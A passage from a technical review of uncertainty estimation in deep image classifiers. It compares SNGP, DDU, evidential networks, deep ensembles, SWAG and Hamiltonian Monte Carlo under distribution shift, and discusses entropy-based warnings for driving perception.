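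SNGP doesn't compute $P_{\text{in}}$ directly. It constrains the hidden layers with spectral normalisation and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Two images with features $h$ and $h'$ have scores with a prior covariance of

$$k(h,h')=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\lVert h-h'\rVert^2\right)$$

Training images therefore reveal a lot about the scores of images with similar features and almost nothing about distant ones. An exact calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training image. SNGP instead passes the features through fixed random weights and a cosine to obtain a vector $\Phi$, chosen so that $\Phi^\top\Phi'\approx k(h,h')$. Each class score is then linear in $\Phi$, and a Laplace approximation gives its variance:

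$$v_c(x)=\Phi^\top\Sigma_c\Phi,\qquad\Sigma_c^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^N p_{ic}(1-p_{ic})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability of class $c$ for training image $i$. Suppose 100 training images share the same features and each gets a probability of 0.9. The sum then has a weight of $100\times0.09=9$. A new image with those features has a variance of $1-9/10=0.1$, while one at a distance of 2 has a variance of $1-0.9e^{-4}\approx0.98$, almost the prior value of 1. The program averages the softmax over this Gaussian, which only requires repeating the output layer.

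Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-10. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is another score for detecting unfamiliar images, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | NLL | ECE | ECE, corrupted images | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.158 | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
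| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.173 | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.971 | 0.832 | 27.1 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.114 | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |
| DUQ | 0.239 | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| SNGP | 0.138 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |

SNGP took a sixth of the ensemble's time and detected unfamiliar images better, but the ensemble gave better probabilities on familiar ones. Removing either spectral normalisation or the Gaussian process from SNGP raised its calibration error on corrupted images to about 0.18.

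Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a flaw in SNGP's random-feature approximation. In a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap after 1,000 examples. After a million, it was as certain there as next to the data, although none of the new examples lay in the gap. Their alternative, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), summarises the training set with a few learned reference points and avoids this problem. With ten points on CIFAR-10, it ran only 3% slower than an ordinary network. Some practitioners still worry about scaling, and Lafage and colleagues left Gaussian processes out of their software library for that reason.

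### DDU and feature density

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that constrained features are enough and that the special output layer is unnecessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax network with residual connections and spectral normalisation. One more pass over the training images then gives the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features $z$ in each class, and its share $\pi_c$ of the images. The density of a new image's features is

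$$q(z)=\sum_c\pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high enough, the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty.

Take two features and two equally common classes, with pedestrians centred on (0, 0), cyclists on (4, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction. For a half-hidden figure at (2, 0), the squared distance to each centre is 4, so the density is

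$$q=2\times\tfrac12\times\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-4/2}\approx0.0215$$

and its logarithm is −3.8. The table adds three other images and the confidence of a softmax layer that fits the two classes perfectly.

| Image | Features | Softmax confidence | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pedestrian | (0, 0.5) | 0.9997 | −2.7 |
| Half-hidden figure | (2, 0) | 0.50 | −3.8 |
| Moose | (2, 5) | 0.50 | −16.3 |
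| Overturned trailer | (−4, 3) | Almost 1 | −15.0 |

Softmax confidence does not distinguish the moose from the half-hidden figure, and it is higher for the trailer than for the pedestrian. A density threshold of −7.1 would accept about 99% of pedestrians and cyclists and reject the moose and the trailer.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this separation on handwritten digits by using a program to select which images a person should label next. Most of the available images were ambiguous, so labelling them did little to improve the network. The network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels when the program selected images using feature density, but peaked at about 50% when it used softmax entropy.

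They also measured how well each method separated CIFAR-10 from other collections, using the AUROC:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a fifth of the passes. SNGP did no better than plain softmax on house numbers. This differs from Liu and colleagues' result, so SNGP's advantage seems to depend on the set-up. DDU adds almost no running time. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* by Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), a network that labels every pixel took 264 milliseconds per image with DDU and 275 without it. An ensemble of three took 876 milliseconds, and five dropout passes took 1,577.

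### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A feature density measures how unusual an image is, but a network can still be right about an unusual image. Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones when the images change. They used corrupted photographs, corrupted street scenes from Cityscapes, and simulated drives in CARLA with rain and a setting sun. The table gives the AUROC, computed per pixel for the driving scenes.

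| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU ranked last in every test and fell below chance in CARLA. Its density score doesn't depend on the prediction, so it can't reflect how close the decision between two classes was. DDU is meant to use density alongside softmax entropy, but Postels and colleagues scored only the density. SNGP was the best single-pass method because its uncertainty comes from the prediction itself. Postels and colleagues report that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but it was marginally behind in their own CARLA results.

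*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up to the SNGP paper, treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important. In a car, DDU's density is a reasonable way to detect unknown objects but a poor indicator of whether the network has misclassified a wet road.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network gets its uncertainty from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible list of class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$:

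$$\text{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c p_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad S=\sum_c\alpha_c$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The network outputs the positive numbers $\alpha_c$ instead of class probabilities. The mean probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/S$, and a larger $S$ concentrates the distribution around that mean. Researchers usually interpret $\alpha_c-1$ as the evidence for class $c$, analogous to a count of observed examples, and $K/S$ as the epistemic uncertainty.

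Two images can have the same mean prediction and very different evidence:

| | Clear image | Strange image |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ for pedestrian, cyclist, empty road | 30, 10, 10 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Mean probabilities | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Total evidence, $S-3$ | 47 | 2 |
| Uncertainty, $3/S$ | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of the pedestrian probability | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A planner given only the means would treat the images alike. With the evidence as well, it could distinguish the first image's well-supported 0.6 from the second's, which is little more than a guess.

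### Does the training loss determine the evidence?

Bengs and colleagues (2022) and Maohao Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that the training loss does not identify epistemic uncertainty. Each training image has one label but no target for the amount of evidence. If the loss is the NLL of the mean prediction, $-\ln(\alpha_y/S)$, multiplying every $\alpha_c$ by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so the data can't determine $S$.

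Another common choice is to average the loss over the Dirichlet distribution. The result does depend on $S$, but it always favours more evidence. For an image that is equally likely to show a pedestrian or a cyclist, the average loss is 0.833 with $\alpha=(2,2)$ and 0.706 with $\alpha=(20,20)$, and it approaches its minimum of 0.693 only as the evidence grows without limit.

Engineers prevent this by adding a penalty, such as $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, for which every $\alpha_c$ is 1. For a group of indistinguishable training images in which a share $\pi_c$ has label $c$, the best output is then

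$$\alpha_c=1+\frac{\pi_c}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the result is (7, 3, 3). Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives the same result after ten images. After 10,000 images it gives (6001, 2001, 2001), but the evidential network still outputs (7, 3, 3). Its evidence depends on $\lambda$, which the engineer chose, rather than on the amount of data. Fixed-rate dropout has the same weakness.

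One defence is that a warning doesn't need a true posterior, only evidence that decreases for unfamiliar images. The basic loss doesn't ensure this either, because it doesn't constrain the output where there are no training images. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two remedies. Prior networks also train on unfamiliar images and learn to give them little evidence, which works only if those images resemble the ones that appear later. Posterior networks derive the evidence from a density fitted to the features, so they need no such images. These remedies answer part of the criticism by adding information that the labels lack, but the scale of the evidence still depends on design choices.

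Tests so far give the defence little support. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods in *probly*, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and averaging three runs. When the networks could abstain on images they were uncertain about, evidential and posterior networks consistently did worse than a single ordinary network. They were also among the worst at detecting pictures of textures and of plants and animals from another collection. Deep ensembles clearly beat the single network on this detection task. Posterior networks can also lose accuracy. In tests by Postels and colleagues, one classified 52% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 61% for an ordinary network, because its density model needed very few features.

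### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

All these methods fail if the moose's features land among the cyclists'. In the earlier example, a moose at (4, 0.5) would have a log density of −2.7 and a confidence of 0.9997, the same as a clear cyclist. Spectral normalisation makes this overlap less likely but can't rule it out, and a better density model wouldn't help.

DDU performs worse when unfamiliar images are harder to distinguish from familiar ones. It separated CIFAR-10 less well from the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 than from house numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of objects outside the ImageNet classes, where a ResNet-50 with DDU reached an AUROC of 0.594. An ensemble of three networks did worse, at 0.555 when scored by disagreement and 0.512 by entropy, so running more networks does not always help.

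Single-pass methods also can't show whether another equally well-trained network would have given a different answer. Gillis and Trappenberg count this as a limitation of SNGP and DDU, although they rate both highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little computation. Before using such a score on the road, a team should test it on unfamiliar objects that resemble the network's known classes, such as wheelchairs, scooters and large animals, because house numbers and random noise are too easy to detect.

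## Independent comparisons under distribution shift

Inventors choose the networks, settings and competing methods for their own tests, which tends to favour their method. Larger comparisons by other researchers are a useful check, though not all are fully independent. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, an inventor of deep ensembles, co-wrote the study by Ovadia and colleagues, in which ensembles performed best. Dmitry Vetrov, an inventor of SWAG, co-wrote *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020). No inventor of SWAG or deep ensembles co-wrote the comparison by Seligmann and colleagues.

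### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, each at five strengths. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. For temperature scaling, they chose the temperature on uncorrupted images. They used ensembles of ten networks and averaged dropout predictions over 128 forward passes. The table gives the quartiles of each method's 80 expected calibration error (ECE) values per dataset, one for each corruption and strength.

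| Method | CIFAR-10, lower | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper | ImageNet, lower | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
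| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as image corruption increased. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a better lower quartile than the ensemble but a much worse upper quartile. An engineer who chose between them using clean or slightly corrupted images could therefore pick the method that fails sooner in bad weather.

Better calibration also didn't guarantee a better Brier score. On ImageNet, dropout's median ECE was less than half the single network's, but its median Brier score was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733).

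An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its lead. Ovadia and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in the single network, which roughly quadruples its weights. The wider network was no better under medium or heavy corruption. But it had less than half as many weights as the ensemble, so this result doesn't rule out Abe and colleagues' argument that a suitable larger network can match an ensemble.

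The same study also used data other than photographs. The researchers simulated shift in a set of 37 million online adverts by replacing categories at random. Under this shift, temperature scaling gave a worse median Brier score than no correction (0.391 against 0.385). On handwritten digits, variational inference performed best under shift, but it was hard to train on larger problems, so a ranking from digits is a poor guide to other data. Ensembles again did best in a test that mixed DNA from known and unknown bacteria, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

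This study did not include SWAG. It also used artificial corruptions, and a real change of camera or city may affect a network differently.

### Recalibrating before comparing

A method can do worse in a comparison only because its confidences are on the wrong scale, which a single fitted temperature would correct. Ashukha and colleagues therefore fit a temperature for each method before computing the negative log-likelihood (NLL). They split the test images randomly into two halves, fit the temperature on one half and compute the NLL on the other, then swap the halves. They average the results over five such splits.

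Correcting the temperature can reverse a result. On ImageNet, giving each member of an ensemble a different random crop of the image improved accuracy but worsened the NLL. After temperature correction, the ensemble with crops was better on both.

On the CIFAR datasets, recalibration removed much of the advantage that Bayesian methods had over a single conventional network. After recalibration, the single network performed about as well as dropout, the Laplace approximation and variational inference on most architectures, and SWAG's lead over it was smaller.

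Ashukha and colleagues also object to comparing methods by how well their uncertainty separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. Each network makes its own mistakes, so each method's AUROC is computed on a different set of errors. This objection applies to the comparison by Postels and colleagues in the previous section, but not to the detection of unfamiliar images, where every method has to separate the same two groups of images.

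### How many ensemble members is a method worth?

Ashukha and colleagues compare methods by the number of networks a deep ensemble needs to match each method's recalibrated NLL. If ensembles of two and three networks score 0.20 and 0.18, a method that scores 0.19 is equivalent to an ensemble of 2.5 networks. To make these comparisons, they trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on each CIFAR dataset, and another 50 on ImageNet.

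The methods fell into three groups. Snapshot ensembles did best, along with a related sampling method that adds noise to SGD and restarts it in cycles. On the CIFAR datasets, the number of independently trained networks these methods matched grew almost in proportion to the number of samples. SWAG was in the middle group, with another method that collects networks from around one training run. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference came last. Many of the methods need dozens of forward passes but perform only as well as an ensemble of a handful of independently trained networks.

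The recalibrated NLL for one of the CIFAR-10 networks shows how the gains level off:

| Method | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| SWAG | 0.230 | 0.182 | 0.171 | 0.160 |
| Cyclical sampling with noise | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.147 |

Using more dropout samples hardly helped. SWAG led at ten samples, but the cyclical method overtook it by 100, probably because the cyclical method's samples come from several modes. Those samples also require much more training.

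The same calculation on the NLLs from Jordahn and colleagues (2025), though without recalibration, makes one SWAG model equivalent to about 1.5 plain networks on CIFAR-100 and about 3.7 for their larger CIFAR-10 network. SWAG's value therefore depends heavily on the task, so a computing budget should not be based on a figure from one benchmark.

On ImageNet, the much simpler method of running one network on many random crops of an image and averaging the outputs came close to a deep ensemble with the same number of passes. When dropout, Laplace and variational inference also used random crops, they did about as well as a single network with crops. It therefore makes sense to try cropping before adopting any of the three. These tests used only images like those in the training set, so they don't show how the methods perform in fog or with a new camera.

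### Shifts that arise in practice

Seligmann and colleagues turned to WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data for practical reasons. They used six of its datasets:

- iWildCam has photographs of animals from automatic cameras, and the test images come from new locations.
- FMoW has satellite images of buildings and land use, and the test images come from different years.
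- RxRx1 has microscope images of cells, and the test images come from new laboratory batches.
- PovertyMap has satellite images of Africa, from which a network estimates local wealth.
- CivilComments has online comments that a network must classify as toxic or harmless.
- Amazon has product reviews, and the test reviews come from new reviewers.

Pretrained networks were fine-tuned on every dataset except PovertyMap, and ensembles usually had five members. The table gives the ECE on the shifted test data. FMoW results are for the region of the world with the lowest accuracy, and "worst group" means the group of comments with the lowest accuracy.

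| Method | iWildCam | FMoW, worst region | RxRx1 | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, all | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.140 | 0.526 | 0.262 | 0.353 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| Dropout | 0.138 | 0.520 | 0.288 | 0.417 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| SWAG | 0.117 | 0.501 | 0.301 | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.032 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.271 | 0.071 | 0.349 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.033 | 0.270 | 0.085 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.040 |

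On the three image datasets, ensembles reduced the error far more than SWAG did. MultiSWAG was no better calibrated than a plain ensemble, though it had the best score for recognising species on iWildCam. SWAG made almost no difference to calibration on PovertyMap either, while an ensemble improved it.

In the worst region of FMoW, the single network classified 31% of images correctly, with an average confidence of about 84%. The ensemble classified 34% correctly, with an average confidence of about 61%. Both were so overconfident that a planner relying on either would make serious mistakes.

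The test may understate SWAG's performance. Seligmann and colleagues gave it the same learning-rate schedule as the other methods instead of one with a high constant rate. They also drew only 10 networks per prediction, whereas Maddox and colleagues used 30.

### SWAG and ensembles on text

When Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned language models, methods such as SWAG calibrated best on the worst group of comments, but over all comments SWAG's ECE was more than ten times that of the single network. On the Amazon reviews, dropout was better calibrated than SWAG. They nevertheless write in their abstract that methods such as SWAG calibrated best when fine-tuning language models.

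The average confidences, which follow from the accuracies and signed calibration errors, explain the reversal:

| Method | Accuracy, all | Confidence, all | Accuracy, worst group | Confidence, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| SWAG | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

SWAG lowered confidence everywhere. This helped in the worst group, where the single network was far too confident, but did harm elsewhere. The difference in confidence between all comments and the worst group shrank from 0.16 to 0.09, so SWAG was no better than the single network at recognising the difficult comments.

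Ensembles brought almost no benefit on either text dataset. In the worst group of comments, the single network and the ensemble were both 42% accurate. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members all stayed in one mode because they started from the same pretrained weights. But their image ensembles also started from shared weights, apart from a new last layer, and improved a lot, so the shared start can't be the whole explanation. Both text experiments used the same small language model, DistilBERT.

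Bayes by Backprop on the last layer was much more accurate than the other single models on the Amazon reviews, but its ECE was 0.154, more than twice that of the single network. A system that must decide when to ask a human should therefore not use it, though one that only needs an answer might.

### A fault in the normalisation layers

Some of the damage from distribution shift is unrelated to uncertainty about weights. Seligmann and colleagues also tested Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images whose test set is visibly different from the training set. The network's batch normalisation layers normally rescale new images with averages stored during training. When they used averages from the current batch of test images instead, the gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted images disappeared.

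A clinic could check for this before adopting an ensemble. The correction needs a batch of images from the new scanner but no labels, so it is less suited to a camera system that must process one frame at a time.

### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference

The approximate Bayesian methods all approximate the posterior, so a natural test is how close they come to it. Izmailov and colleagues built a reference for this test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the training loss. The method gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and proposes the end point as a new sample. An acceptance test corrects for the errors from these steps.

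Each step needs the slope of the loss over the whole training set. Izmailov and colleagues follow the particle for a time of

$$\tau=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. With their prior variance of 1/5, $\tau$ is about 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001, that takes the 70,248 passes per sample mentioned in the first section, which they spread over 512 processors.

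They ran three chains from different starting points to check whether the sampling had converged. For 91% of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10, samples varied little more between chains than within one chain. But the distributions of some weights clearly differed between chains. The reference is therefore better for predictions than for weights, although Seligmann and colleagues mention later criticism that even the predictions agree too little between chains.

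### Does being closer to the posterior help?

Seligmann and colleagues used total variation to measure how far each method's predictions are from the reference. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If the reference gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a method gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, and its last four columns show results under the heaviest corruption.

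| Method | Distance, clean | Distance, corrupted | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.172 | 0.390 | 68.9% | 0.217 | 1.494 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 0.310 | 73.3% | 0.075 | 0.937 |
| Dropout | 0.132 | 0.277 | 62.9% | 0.141 | 1.312 |
| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.277 | 69.6% | 0.018 | 0.927 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.107 | 0.228 | 72.8% | 0.082 | 0.841 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0 | 0 | 59.2% | 0.055 | 1.225 |

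SWAG came closer to the reference than the deep ensemble did, and MultiSWAG came closer still. But distance from the reference predicted accuracy and calibration poorly. SWAG and dropout were equally far from the reference on corrupted images, yet SWAG was more accurate and much better calibrated. The ensemble was further from the reference than SWAG and dropout, but more accurate.

SWAG's low ECE under heavy corruption is partly coincidental. It was underconfident by 0.042 on clean images, so its confidence happened to match its accuracy more closely when corruption reduced that accuracy. MultiSWAG was underconfident by 0.099 on clean images, where its NLL was worse than the ensemble's (0.258 against 0.174), and it overtook the ensemble only at the heaviest corruption. This helps explain why MultiSWAG did well on blurred images in Wilson and Izmailov's tests but less well on clean images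 in Jordahn and colleagues' tests.

The reference's accuracy is not directly comparable with the accuracies in the other rows. It was lower than the single network's even on clean images (90.3% against 92.5%), which suggests that the networks had different training data or settings.

The comparison in the first section is fairer because Izmailov and colleagues trained all methods on the same images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a near-exact inference method, did best on clean images but badly on corrupted ones. It was slightly better than a deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 when those images were house numbers. A specialised method based on distances between features reached 0.991, so even near-exact inference does not remove the need for a good detector.

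### Why the exact average fails on noisy images

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a companion paper by Izmailov and other colleagues, explains why. Suppose one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. A weight that multiplies this pixel has no effect on the output for these images, so the training data contain no information about it. Its posterior therefore equals its prior, and each sampled network has a random value for this weight.

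Conventional training treats the weight differently. The images exert no pull on it, but weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

During training and on clean test images, neither treatment makes any difference. Now suppose a noisy camera gives 100 such pixels a value of 0.5 each. With a prior variance of 1/5, they add a random amount to each unit in the next layer, with a standard deviation of

$$0.5\times\sqrt{100\times\tfrac15}\approx2.2$$

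They add almost nothing in the conventional network. Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't undo the damage, because the disturbance passes through further nonlinear layers and can distort the features the answer depends on.

Few photographic datasets have pixels that are always black, but the argument applies to any combination of pixels that stays constant in training. In smooth images, for example, the difference between neighbouring pixels is close to zero. The training data therefore barely constrain the weights that respond to this difference, and pixel noise makes the difference large. Consistent with this, Izmailov and colleagues found that their samples were much less robust than conventional networks to many kinds of noise.

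SWAG largely avoids this failure because it underestimates the posterior's variance in these directions, which keeps the corresponding weights close to zero. The members of a deep ensemble also have weights near zero there. A wide posterior correctly reflects that the data don't determine these weights, but using weights drawn at random from it gives poor predictions under distribution shift.

### Cold posteriors

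If the posterior is too wide in some directions, making it narrower might improve predictions. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that it does, even on ordinary test data. They sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto\bigl(p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, not on class scores as in temperature scaling. For a Gaussian posterior it multiplies the variance by $T$, so $T=0.01$ makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. Wenzel and colleagues found that the true posterior, with $T=1$, predicted worse than a single conventional network, while "cold" posteriors, with $T<1$, did better. If this result held generally, it would undermine the main argument for Bayesian averaging.

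Izmailov and colleagues dispute this. Using the same two kinds of network, they found that $T=1$ beat both conventional training and deep ensembles. On film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL of the temperatures they tried. They attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. The effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code.

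Augmentation could have this effect because it makes each photograph count as more than one example. If the flipped and cropped versions of a photograph provided as much information as four independent photographs, its likelihood should be raised to the fourth power. Setting $T=1/4$ does this, but it also sharpens the prior.

The evidence for this explanation is good for the networks tested, but those networks were small, and Izmailov and Wilson had long argued for Bayesian deep learning. The explanation also gives engineers limited reassurance, since augmentation is standard in computer vision. They have a practical reason to tune the width of the posterior, as SWAG's users already tune its scale.

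The two sides are closer under distribution shift. Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made their own networks considerably more robust to noise. The black pixels may explain this, since the random disturbance falls from 2.2 to 0.22 at $T=0.01$.

### Do the results hold for newer vision models?

The comparisons from 2019 to 2023 are partly outdated because all their image networks were convolutional. Minderer and colleagues' results for newer designs suggest that a single pretrained vision transformer may need less help than the ResNets of Ovadia and colleagues did, and that the gain from an ensemble may be smaller. The 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues also used a ResNet, so it doesn't settle this.

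For a team that fine-tunes a pretrained vision transformer, the most important open question is whether its ensembles will behave like Seligmann and colleagues' image ensembles or their text ensembles. The team can test this by fine-tuning only two copies with different random seeds. If the copies make nearly the same mistakes on data from a new camera or site, more copies are unlikely to help.

The studies cover different data and only partly overlap in their methods:

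| Study | Data | Shift | Networks | SWAG tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup posts, adverts, bacterial DNA | Rotated and shifted digits, corrupted photographs, randomised advert categories, unfamiliar topics and bacteria | LeNet, ResNet-20, ResNet-50 and small networks for text, adverts and DNA | No |
| Ashukha and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | None | VGG-16, PreResNet-110 and 164, WideResNet, ResNet-50 | Yes |
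| Seligmann and colleagues | Six WILDS datasets, CIFAR-10 | New places, years, laboratory batches and reviewers; corrupted photographs | ResNet-18, 20 and 50, DenseNet-121, DistilBERT | Yes, alone and in ensembles |
| Izmailov and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film reviews, five small tables of numbers | Corrupted photographs, unfamiliar images | ResNet-20, a small text network, a network with one hidden layer | Only on the tables of numbers |

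## Turning predictions into a warning

For a single image, SWAG, dropout and ensembles each produce several lists of class probabilities. A warning system has to reduce these lists to one number and compare it with a threshold. The warning can fail at either step, even if the sampled predictions are good.

### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose $M$ sampled networks give an image the probability lists $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)=-\sum_c\bar p_c\ln\bar p_c$. The expected entropy reverses the order: the program computes the entropy of each network's list and then averages the results. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

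$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m)$$

For a finite set of networks, this equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, so it grows as the networks disagree more. Fort and colleagues used this divergence to compare ensembles with samples from a single run.

Take two images for which the average prediction is 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist:

| | Every network gives 0.5 | Half give 0.99 and half give 0.01 |
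|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 |

Unlike predictive entropy, mutual information can distinguish the two images. Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. They reason that fixing a single network removes any doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must come from the data.

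### Do the two parts separate?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the algebra but reject this interpretation. Consider a learner that has seen no data, so that every probability of "pedestrian" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible, yet mutual information makes up only 28% of the total entropy. Mutual information peaks when half the networks give a probability of 1 and the other half give 0. Those predictions rule out an ambiguous image, so they reflect more knowledge than a learner with no data has. The researchers conclude that mutual information measures conflict between networks rather than ignorance.

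Expected entropy has a related weakness, because it averages over the networks' current predictions. If the networks have learned little, their estimate of the noise in the data is also poor. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two image collections. More images don't make each image less noisy, so the aleatoric estimate should not have fallen, but in three of the four cases it started high and fell. The estimates also depended on the method. When they tested networks trained on rectangles with irregular polygons, both expected entropy and mutual information rose for the ensemble, but almost only mutual information rose for the Laplace approximation.

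*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, gives larger-scale evidence. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including SWAG, dropout and deep ensembles. For every method, ranking the test images by either of the two parts gave a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. An engineer who computes both parts therefore learns little more than by computing one.

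Some correlation is to be expected because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training set, so networks also learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They tested only networks trained on plenty of data, and note that the two parts might separate better when data are scarce.

Other researchers have looked for better measures. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measuring both kinds of uncertainty for each class separately. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) compares the Bayesian approach with credal sets, sets of plausible predictions with no probabilities attached. Gillis and Trappenberg compare mutual information with measures based on the differences between pairs of networks.

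The criticism matters less for a warning system than for some other uses. A planner only needs a number that rises when the network is likely to be wrong, whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. But a team that uses mutual information to decide whether more training images would help is relying on the separation between the two, and the evidence for that separation is weak.

### Wrong answers and unknown objects

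A warning system may have to find images that the network gets wrong (failure detection) or images unlike its training data (out-of-distribution detection). Suppose 100 of 1,000 camera frames show snow, which was absent from training. The network misclassifies 20 of the snowy frames and 45 of the other 900. A detector that flags exactly the snowy frames has an AUROC of 1 for out-of-distribution detection, but it catches only 20 of the 65 errors and flags 80 frames that the network classified correctly.

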